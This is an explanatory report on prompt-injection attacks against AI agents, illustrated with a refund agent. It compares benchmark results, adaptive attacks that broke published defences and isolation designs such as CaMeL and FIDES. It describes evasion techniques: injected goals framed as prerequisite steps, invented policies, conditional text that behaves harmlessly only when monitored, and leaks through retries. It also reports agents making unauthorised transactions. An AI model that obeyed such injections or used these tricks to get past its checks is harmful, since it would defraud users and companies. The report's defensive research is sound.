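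The classifier that checks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent does not see tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic withholds the explanations because they could contain persuasive excuses for a dangerous call. An attacker therefore has to get past the filter on incoming text and also make the agent request something that looks safe to a classifier the attacker cannot address directly. However, the attacker's text can still reach a classifier isolated in this way through a call's arguments, for example when the agent copies text from a ticket into the body of an email.

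Isolation also removes evidence, so Anthropic's classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses among those real cases, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission for it. These cases were not injections, but the same failure matters for the refund agent.

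The request "Handle ticket 4417" doesn't specify what the agent should do. A checker that is given only this request, the refund policy and a proposed change of bank details can reject the change, because the policy gives customers no authority to ask for it. But if the agent proposes a $400 credit, the checker cannot determine whether the company owes $400 or $40 without the customer's payment records. The harness would have to supply those records from the billing system, because the ticket may misstate them.

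## How often attacks succeed, and how this is measured

The low success rates reported for attacks on MELON, AgentSentry and AgentVisor were mostly measured with fixed sets of attacks. A real attacker can study a defence, write a new attack and try more than once. A published rate therefore means little unless the reader knows who wrote the attacks, how many tries they had and what counted as a success.

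### What a test consists of

Someone testing the refund agent has to make five choices.

| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| User task | Handle ticket 4417, which reports a double charge |
| Injected goal | Replace a reseller's bank details |
| Place for the injection | The body of the ticket |
| Number of attempts | 15 tickets, each worded differently |
| Check of the final state | A program compares the reseller's record before and after |

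The first three choices make up a scenario. The check works best as ordinary code that reads the database. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an attacker's text can also mislead a language model judging the outcome. But a program finds only what its author thought to look for, and one that compares bank details would miss an inflated credit. Because an agent that does nothing resists every attack, the tester also has to record whether the customer got her refund.

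The same test can produce very different success rates depending on whether attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario. In July 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing how it tested the model. Its browser test had 129 scenarios and allowed ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in 3.70% of all attempts, but 11 scenarios, or 8.5%, had at least one success. The rate by scenario is more relevant to a company whose attacker can try again.

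Agents sometimes make unauthorised changes with no attacker involved, so a careful tester also runs the agent without an injection. Otherwise, the tester might blame some of these mistakes on injected text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, and in 4.3% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask for approval.

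### AgentDojo

Most academic work on agent defences uses AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own tools and data. Some of the emails, files and transaction records contain slots where a tester can insert text. The agent attempts a user's task, and short programs check whether it completed the task and whether it reached the attacker's goal. The current version pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace.

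| Workplace | User tasks | Injected goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

Office work accounts for 59% of the 949 pairs, so an average over all of them mainly reflects agents that handle email and calendars. Banking, the category closest to the refund agent, accounts for 15%.

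The best models now score so close to perfect on tests of this kind that the tests can't show further progress. Anthropic writes that Claude models "have saturated most public benchmarks" in this way. It stopped using one external benchmark for that reason, and OpenAI dropped two of its own tests. Neither company includes an AgentDojo score in its prompt injection results for Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

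The standard attacks that come with AgentDojo are saturated, but its tasks can still be useful. Testers can put any text in the slots, and new text can produce very different results.

The success rate also depends on the position of the slot. In Wen and colleagues' four-round tasks, injections worked far more often when the agent read them early. A benchmark that spread its injections evenly over the first three rounds would show an average success rate of about 27%, less than half the rate for round one, which is when the refund agent reads its ticket. A company should therefore test injections at the point where its own agent would read them.

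### Attacks tuned to the defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The automated attacks all followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. The researchers used three automated methods and one human one:

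- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to adjust the text. The researchers found these unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work.
- Search has a language model rewrite the most promising attacks over many generations.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest to break the defences by hand.

Two of the 12 defences mainly address jailbreaks. The other ten address prompt injection.

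| Defence | How it works | Result of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model with reserved markers | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on preference pairs | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
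| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Repeats each step with the user's request hidden | 95% |

The result for Meta-SecAlign is especially informative because the researchers tested new attacks against the same defence on the same AgentDojo tasks. The attack success rate rose from about 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the new ones. On the same benchmark, the rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as little as 1% to above 95%.

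Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. Some presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to finish before it could do the user's task. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, can't stop this because the injected step appears to be part of that request. Others cited an invented company policy. A classifier strict enough to catch such a text would also flag many ordinary business emails.

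As its design suggests, MELON failed against texts that worked only when the real request was present. The search found such texts in 76% of cases without using any knowledge of how MELON worked. When the attacker did have that knowledge, it wrote conditional instructions that told the model to behave harmlessly if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

These rates describe what an attacker can achieve after a long search, not the chance that a first message works. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets, and the search against the classifiers had access to each classifier's confidence score. The person sending tickets to the refund agent sees only a reply and perhaps a credit. The researchers did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break.

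The human results weaken that objection. Contest participants had limited information and feedback, yet on a subset of scenarios they collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Hundreds of people working on a few scenarios put in far more effort than one refund fraudster would, but a widely used commercial agent faces something closer to the contest because many attackers can study the same product.

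None of the 12 defences in the study separates the part of an agent that makes decisions from the part that reads outside text, and none relies on permissions enforced outside the model. The study also predates AgentSentry and AgentVisor. The researchers did not test a model trained against an attacker that keeps improving, an approach OpenAI has since used with GPT-Red. They expected it to do better, because in earlier research on image classifiers only training with freshly optimised attacks had produced meaningful robustness. They still considered detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, who may well write most of the malicious tickets a company receives.

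### The Gray Swan benchmark

Developers now rely more on recent attacks that people wrote against strong models. Anthropic and OpenAI use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan built it with government institutes in Britain and the United States and several model developers. The benchmark extends an earlier public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (2026).

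For the version that Anthropic reports, participants attacked agents in 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. Their goals included stealing data, destroying it and making unintended payments. The benchmark keeps 1,130 distinct attacks that worked on several models. The table gives the estimated probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
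|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards. It tested the others through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, so the test conditions did not obviously favour Claude.

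However, the attacks date from early 2026, before Opus 5 existed, and nobody adapted them to it. Anthropic warns that results for one Google model aren't comparable because contestants were attacking that model as they wrote the attacks. Opus 5 would probably do worse against people who had spent weeks attacking it. Anthropic usually tests this through a programme that pays outsiders to attack its newest model, but the programme was not ready when the card came out.

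OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra uses a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, some of them from April. Within 15 attempts, 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Astra, which was tested with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate on Anthropic's set was 20.0%, so the larger set seems harder, and Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Scaling Astra's rate by the ratio between Sol's two rates gives about 6%, but the difference in difficulty may vary by model.

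OpenAI's internal tests show a bigger improvement, with indirect injections succeeding 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77% against Sol. These percentages measure how often attacks succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions about the earlier model's results.

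Another test in the same card shows how much the environment affects results. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access, and repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did, although Sol had resisted more than 96% of OpenAI's ordinary indirect injections.

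According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test the company reports. But Anthropic also says Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's tests for Opus 5 place the injection in a tool's output, so a company that pastes tickets into user messages should test that route separately.

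### Differences between kinds of task

A model that resists injections in one kind of work may not resist them in another. Anthropic ran three further tests with attackers who could refine their methods. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

| Model | Coding | Computer screen | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
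| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 with safeguards | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0% |

Mythos 5 came second on the Gray Swan benchmark, but almost a third of browser attacks on it succeeded. Sonnet 5 scored worse on Gray Swan but was the most resistant model in the browser tests. A company that picked a model by its Gray Swan score alone could therefore make a poor choice for an agent that reads web pages. The refund agent uses tools and doesn't use a screen, so the tool-use scenarios are the closest match, but Anthropic's card combines them with the others in one score.

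In the last row, the safeguards for coding and the computer screen are filters that inspect tool results before the model acts, while the browser safeguard is Anthropic's auto mode, which adds the classifier that checks tool calls. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.8% of scenarios. The scenarios already contained attacks by professional testers, so the result may not hold against someone who tunes an attack to auto mode. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, stacking several detectors did not stop adaptive attacks, though none of those detectors checked tool calls without access to the attacker's text.

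### What repetition does

An attacker who fails can send another ticket. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

Running the formula backwards turns Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts into a rate per attempt:

$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.020)^{1/15} \approx 0.13\%.$$

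The software company in the running example receives about five malicious tickets a day. If each had a 0.13% chance of success, the company would have an even chance of at least one successful attack within about 100 days.

However, the formula predicts poorly because attempts are not independent. Older results show this most clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results for that model after one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen. The table compares the rate the formula predicts from a single attempt with the rate testers measured.

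| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

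The measured rate is lower every time, and the gap widens with more attempts. This happens because scenarios differ in difficulty. An average of 5% could mean that attacks succeed once in 20 attempts in every scenario, or that they succeed every time in one scenario out of 20 and never in the others. In the second case, further attempts don't help the attacker.

Anthropic's test of Opus 5 on a computer screen is close to the second case. The attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%). All 15 successes came in a single scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 15 successes would have been spread across about nine scenarios on average.

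A company that runs one agent needs to know which kind of scenario its agent resembles. If the refund agent resembles the scenario where attacks succeeded, an attacker who sends ten tickets has about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with the roughly 5% implied by the average rate. If it resembles the other 13 scenarios, the chance may be close to zero, though 200 failures in a row show only that the success rate per attempt is probably below about 1.8%.

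Other kinds of dependence between attempts can raise or lower an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who learns from each reply will improve, so his tenth ticket may have a better chance than his first. A benchmark that draws its 15 attempts from a fixed collection can't capture this. But an attacker who resends the same idea in slightly different words gains little. A company may also notice a run of strange tickets and block the sender. Anthropic cites this as a reason its tests, which allow up to 200 attempts on each scenario, are harsher than real attacks.

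### FrontierBreach and enterprise tasks

The highest recent attack success rates for leading models come from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark published in November 2026 by PromptArmor, which sells AI security products. *FrontierBreach* takes realistic professional tasks from the GDPval collection and adds injections based on attacks that PromptArmor's own researchers have found. In one type of task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without authorisation.

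| Model | Attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

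The benchmark seems to be small. Every score on PromptArmor's leaderboard matches a whole number of successful attacks out of 210, and the intervals are about as wide as 210 separate trials would give. PromptArmor also labels the results "k=5". If this means that it ran each case five times, there are only 42 different cases. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would then be five successful attacks, which could all come from one case where the attack worked on every run. Runs of the same case tend to give the same result, so the real uncertainty would also be greater than the intervals show.

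Chance still can't plausibly explain the large differences, such as Grok 4.5 failing about 192 times in 210 and GPT-6 Astra about 16. The order of Astra, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 is much less certain, because their intervals overlap heavily. Newer models weren't always safer. Grok improved greatly between versions 4.5 and 4.7, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did considerably worse than Kimi K3.

Opus 5's 10.0% rate in PromptArmor's test is 50 times its single-attempt rate of 0.2% on the Gray Swan benchmark. If PromptArmor gave the attacker five attempts at each case, the gap is about tenfold, since 0.2% per attempt would give about 1% after five. PromptArmor's tasks are longer, which gives the agent more to read and more chances to go wrong, and its attacks are newer.

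How the attacks were selected probably also explains part of the gap. PromptArmor advertises that its attacks succeed against leading models more often than any other benchmark's, so it had a reason to keep only the attacks that worked. Gray Swan also selected successful attacks, but they had succeeded against models from early 2026. Attacks chosen for their success are useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but they can't show what share of real malicious tickets would succeed, because real attackers also send many bad attempts.

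None of these benchmarks includes a customer who asks for a slightly larger refund than she is owed, so a company has to test its own agent for that. To show that fewer than one malicious ticket in 1,000 can change a reseller's bank details, the company would have to run about 3,700 attempts with no successes. Those attempts would need to come from people or models that know how the agent's defences work. The company would also have to repeat them whenever it changed the model, because the new version could differ from the old one as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro did from Kimi K3.

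## Agent designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Some researchers have designed agents that limit the damage a model can do if it follows planted instructions, so a company depends less on how each new model handles such text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle behind these designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". These are actions that can harm the system or its surroundings, such as changing a reseller's bank details.

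The refund agent can't follow this principle fully, because a ticket is supposed to lead to a credit. But its developers can decide in advance which actions a ticket may lead to, and let the ticket affect only details that ordinary software can check.

### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program between the two models, stores each untrusted text under a variable name and passes only that name to the privileged model.

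Suppose an employee asks for a summary of ticket 4417. The privileged model requests the ticket, and the controller fetches it and reports that the text is stored as VAR1. The privileged model then asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and displays it to the employee. If the ticket contains an instruction to change bank details, the quarantined model may well obey, but it can only produce a strange summary.

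As the one exception, Willison allowed the controller to show the privileged model an answer that software can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories, because such an answer cannot contain an instruction.

He also called his proposal "pretty bad". The design makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. It also doesn't protect a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request.

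Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a further weakness. If the privileged model asks for the customer's email address from a ticket and then sends a document to that address, an attacker can supply the address and receive the document without adding a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms, with machine-checked proofs about a formal version of the design, that an injection can't add a call but can still leak data. For example, it can make the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply that the agent then sends.

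### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list the dual-model design as one of six patterns, each of which gives up some of an agent's flexibility.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and may not see their results | Get the model to pick the wrong action, if he writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading untrusted text and may not add any later | Change what a planned call contains, such as the body of an email |
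| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document, and no document may affect how the agent reads another | Get his own document misclassified |
| Dual model | The model that has tools may not read untrusted text | Supply false values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before untrusted text arrives, and the text may not alter the program | Supply false values |
| Context minimisation | The user's message may not stay in the context once the agent has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

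"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends the action selector and context minimisation for a customer service chatbot. An action selector could handle ticket 4417 if the company wrote ordinary code that finds duplicate payments on an account and credits them. The model would only choose between running that code, cancelling a subscription and passing the ticket to a person. A dishonest ticket could start the search for duplicates, but the search would find none. However, programmers have to write an action for every kind of ticket, and the model can't combine actions in ways they did not foresee.

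### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known version of the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The program calls the quarantined model only to fill in values.

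Suppose an employee writes, "Ticket 4417 reports a double charge. Credit the extra payment and email the customer." The privileged model, which sees this request and the tool descriptions but not the ticket, might write:

```
ticket  = read_ticket(4417)
invoice = ask_quarantined("Which invoice was paid twice?", ticket)
amount  = ask_quarantined("How much was the extra payment?", ticket)
issue_credit(invoice, amount)
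send_email(ticket.sender, "We have credited your extra payment.")
```

The interpreter tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the tags record the value's sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). A value computed from other values inherits their sources, so the invoice number and the amount both count as coming from the ticket. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

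The table follows the program through three versions of the ticket. In each, the company owes the customer $40.

| Line | Honest ticket | Ticket that also orders a change of bank details | Ticket that falsely claims $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Interpreter stores the text and tags it as an outsider's | Same | Same |
| Find the invoice | Correct number | Correct number, or a wrong one if the quarantined model obeys the attacker | Correct number |
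| Find the amount | $40 | $40, or a wrong amount if the quarantined model obeys | $400 |
| Issue the credit | $40, if the policy accepts amounts from tickets | Whatever the two lines above returned, under the same condition | $400, under the same condition |
| Send the email | Fixed sentence to the ticket's sender | Same | Same |

No line of the program changes bank details, so the interpreter never makes that call, whatever the quarantined model does. Rewording the injected text won't help the attacker either, because the model that writes the program never reads it.

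The false amount is harder to stop. A strict policy that accepts amounts only from trusted sources would block both the $400 credit and the legitimate $40 one, since both figures came from a ticket, while a lenient policy would allow both.

The better fix is to have the third line look up the overpayment in the billing system, so that a false amount in the ticket has no effect. The amount's tag still lists the ticket as a source, because the ticket supplied the invoice number. The policy therefore has to accept an amount from the billing system even when the invoice number came from a ticket. An attacker could then use this line only to trigger the refund of a genuine overpayment.

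The email's fixed sentence contains nothing private. But if the program had added another customer's balance, a policy could deny the call because the balance's readers tag, which lists who may see it, would not include the ticket's sender.

Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 30.7% | 0% |
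| Tasks completed without an attack | 63.5% | 30.0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 48.3% | 33.4% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports almost the same result from its own adaptation of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeL is also slow, because a single task may require the model to write a program, rewrite it after errors and consult the quarantined model several times (*ToolFence*, 2026).

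### FIDES and the rule for combining labels

A planner that must write the whole program in advance has to predict what the tools will return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. FIDES protects that loop with information-flow control, which labels data by trust or secrecy, carries the labels through every step, and checks them before an action.

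Each piece of data has a trust label, $T$ for trusted or $U$ for untrusted, and a set $R$ of people who may read it. When the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the labels combine as

$$t_z = t_x \sqcup t_y, \qquad R_z = R_x \cap R_y .$$

The operation $\sqcup$ gives $T$ only if both inputs are $T$, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Only people who may read both inputs may read the result. For example, if support and finance staff may read an internal note, and support staff and the customer may read the customer's ticket, only support staff may read a text based on both.

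Before a consequential call to tool $f$ with arguments $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the harness checks that

$$t_f \sqcup t_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup t_n = T,$$

where $t_f$ is the label of the context in which the model chose the call. For a call that sends data out, it can also check that every recipient is in the data's set of readers.

Take the call that credits ticket 4417's invoice. If the model has seen only the employee's request and the refund policy, $t_f$ is $T$. The invoice number came from the ticket, so its label is $U$. The amount came from the billing system, but the lookup used the invoice number, so its label is also $U$. The result is

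$$T \sqcup U \sqcup U = U,$$

and the harness blocks the credit. A company can write a looser policy that exempts these two arguments and checks only $t_f$. The credit then goes ahead, because no untrusted text influenced the decision to issue one.

FIDES keeps $t_f$ trusted by storing untrusted results in variables, as Willison proposed, but it also lets the model open a variable and read it. If the model opens the ticket, its context becomes untrusted, and from then on the harness blocks every call that requires a trusted context. The model can avoid this by having a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ticket reports a double charge. The attacker may control the answer, but one bit can't contain an instruction, so a company may decide to let the agent act on it.

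In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its label checks off and to zero with them on. It reached zero partly because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field in which at least one AgentDojo attack plants text. A company has to work out which fields an outsider can reach, and FIDES does not protect against attacks planted in a field the company wrongly labels as trusted.

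The next table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack. The last column gives the share of tasks where the right sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads.

| Workplace | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks | Steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
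| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

In three of the four workplaces, hiding text in variables recovered much of the task completion lost to the label checks. But FIDES completed only about half of the banking tasks, which are the closest to the refund agent's work. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the harness blocks the payment, as the designers intended.

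In one banking task, the agent found a way around this. The user had asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged the transactions by their amounts and dates, which were labeled trusted, and never opened the descriptions that outsiders had written. Its context therefore stayed trusted, so it could change the password. The refund agent could likewise find a double charge from payment records alone.

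Stronger models use the variables better. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The tests did not include the yes-or-no answers, so they don't measure how well that feature works.

### AgentSys

Wen and colleagues designed AgentSys to complete more tasks than CaMeL, at the price of a weaker guarantee. The main agent chooses its calls as usual, but it never sees a tool's raw output:

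1. The main agent calls a tool and states which fields it wants back, for example an invoice number, an amount and a short description of the complaint.
2. The harness runs the tool and gives the output to a temporary worker agent, which does not see the user's request or the main agent's history.
3. The worker fills in the fields. If it wants to call a tool that changes something, another model first checks the call against the user's request and a record of earlier calls, without seeing any tool output.
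4. If that check fails, a further model deletes anything resembling an instruction from the output, and the worker starts again.
5. The harness passes the worker's answer to the main agent if it is valid JSON, and discards everything else.

The main agent must name the fields before it sees any output, so an attacker can't persuade it to ask for additional ones. Planted text also disappears with the worker instead of staying in the main agent's context.

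With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, AgentSys cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than without a defence, possibly because a shorter context helped it stay on task. Separate contexts contributed most to the drop in successful attacks. Without the checker and deletion step, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time, but the agent completed only 56.1% of ordinary tasks. With the checker and deletion step but no separate contexts, attacks succeeded 8.62% of the time.

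Unlike CaMeL, AgentSys lets some of the attacker's words reach the model that makes decisions. The field describing the complaint is free text, so the worker could copy an instruction into it. The JSON test would not catch this, because a malicious sentence is still valid JSON. The checker would also miss it, because it examines only the workers' calls, not the main agent's. A developer could reduce the risk by asking for numbers and fixed categories wherever possible, which would bring AgentSys closer to the yes-or-no answers in FIDES.

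### One protected agent instructing another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the first agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarising all job applicants. The first agent got the data from a second agent, had a quarantined model summarise it, and asked a third agent to send the summary.

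An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The instruction did not change the programs that the first two agents ran. But the first agent included the summary in its message to the third, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The third agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Coding agents have had the same fault when a harness presented one agent's copied text to another as a user message.

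Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message between agents into an instruction and values from tools. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction but can't see the values, which the agent's program can still use. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags when they pass between agents.

The fix was tested on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, using five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the repaired version. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used the gap between agents. Success rates without a defence varied widely by model, from 36.1% against GPT-4.1 to none of 949 attacks against GPT-5.5, so these attacks can't show what CaMeL adds to a strong model.

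### Gaps in the tracking

Tags protect data only if the interpreter updates them correctly, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two cases where CaMeL's interpreter does not. In one, skipping a line of code leaks a secret. Suppose a program sets a marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never tags the marker as secret. A later line can then send an email if the marker is "yes", and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

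The other gap is in the software around the interpreter, which reruns a program that fails. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on secret data, so someone who can trigger many runs and see which ones fail can extract the secret one bit at a time. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a related risk, in which an attacker who can see the arguments of blocked calls may learn private data from them. A company should therefore be careful about who can read its error messages.

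Neither gap would let a ticket change bank details, because both concern leaks. They are also hard to exploit from a ticket, since the outsider doesn't write the program and would need the privileged model to produce one with the right structure. Still, CaMeL came without a proof that its tracking works, and a proof would have exposed errors of this kind.

Garby and colleagues therefore built an interpreter and used the proof checker Lean to prove its tracking correct. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Such a proof shows only that the software enforces the labels and exceptions its developers chose, even if they chose badly.

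### Writing the policies

Willison quotes the CaMeL researchers as saying that they have not solved prompt injection, partly because somebody has to specify the policies and keep them up to date. He adds that he still struggles with such rules after two decades in application security.

In the AgentDojo policies, Nikolaou and colleagues counted 28 rules on trusted arguments for tools that change something, and tagging rules for the output of 46 other functions. These policies cover only four simulated workplaces with small, fixed sets of tools. The refund agent has just six tools, but its company would still have to decide who may read each CRM field, which values a ticket may supply and what counts as proof of an approval. It would have to revise those decisions whenever it added a field or a tool.

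A CaMeL policy also looks at one call at a time, which makes rules about order awkward to write. *CaMeLoT*, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the whole program before any tool runs. A company could give it the rule

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{change bank details} \Rightarrow \text{reseller already confirmed}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path through the program". If some path breaks the rule, *CaMeLoT* describes that path to the privileged model and asks for a corrected program. The agent therefore finds out before it has done half the job and has something to undo.

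In a simulated security team, *CaMeLoT* caught all seven unsafe programs that the researchers wrote, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the comparison shows what *CaMeLoT* adds but not how often a company would need it. *CaMeLoT* can't check facts that emerge only during a run, such as who currently has access to a file, so it still needs CaMeL's checks.

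### What isolation costs

An isolated agent can fail at a harmless task because the privileged model wrote a bad program or because a policy blocked a good one, and the two causes call for different remedies. When Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In 22 of the 48 failures, the program ran but did not do what the user wanted. Policies blocked at least 17 of the other 26 and probably most of the remaining nine.

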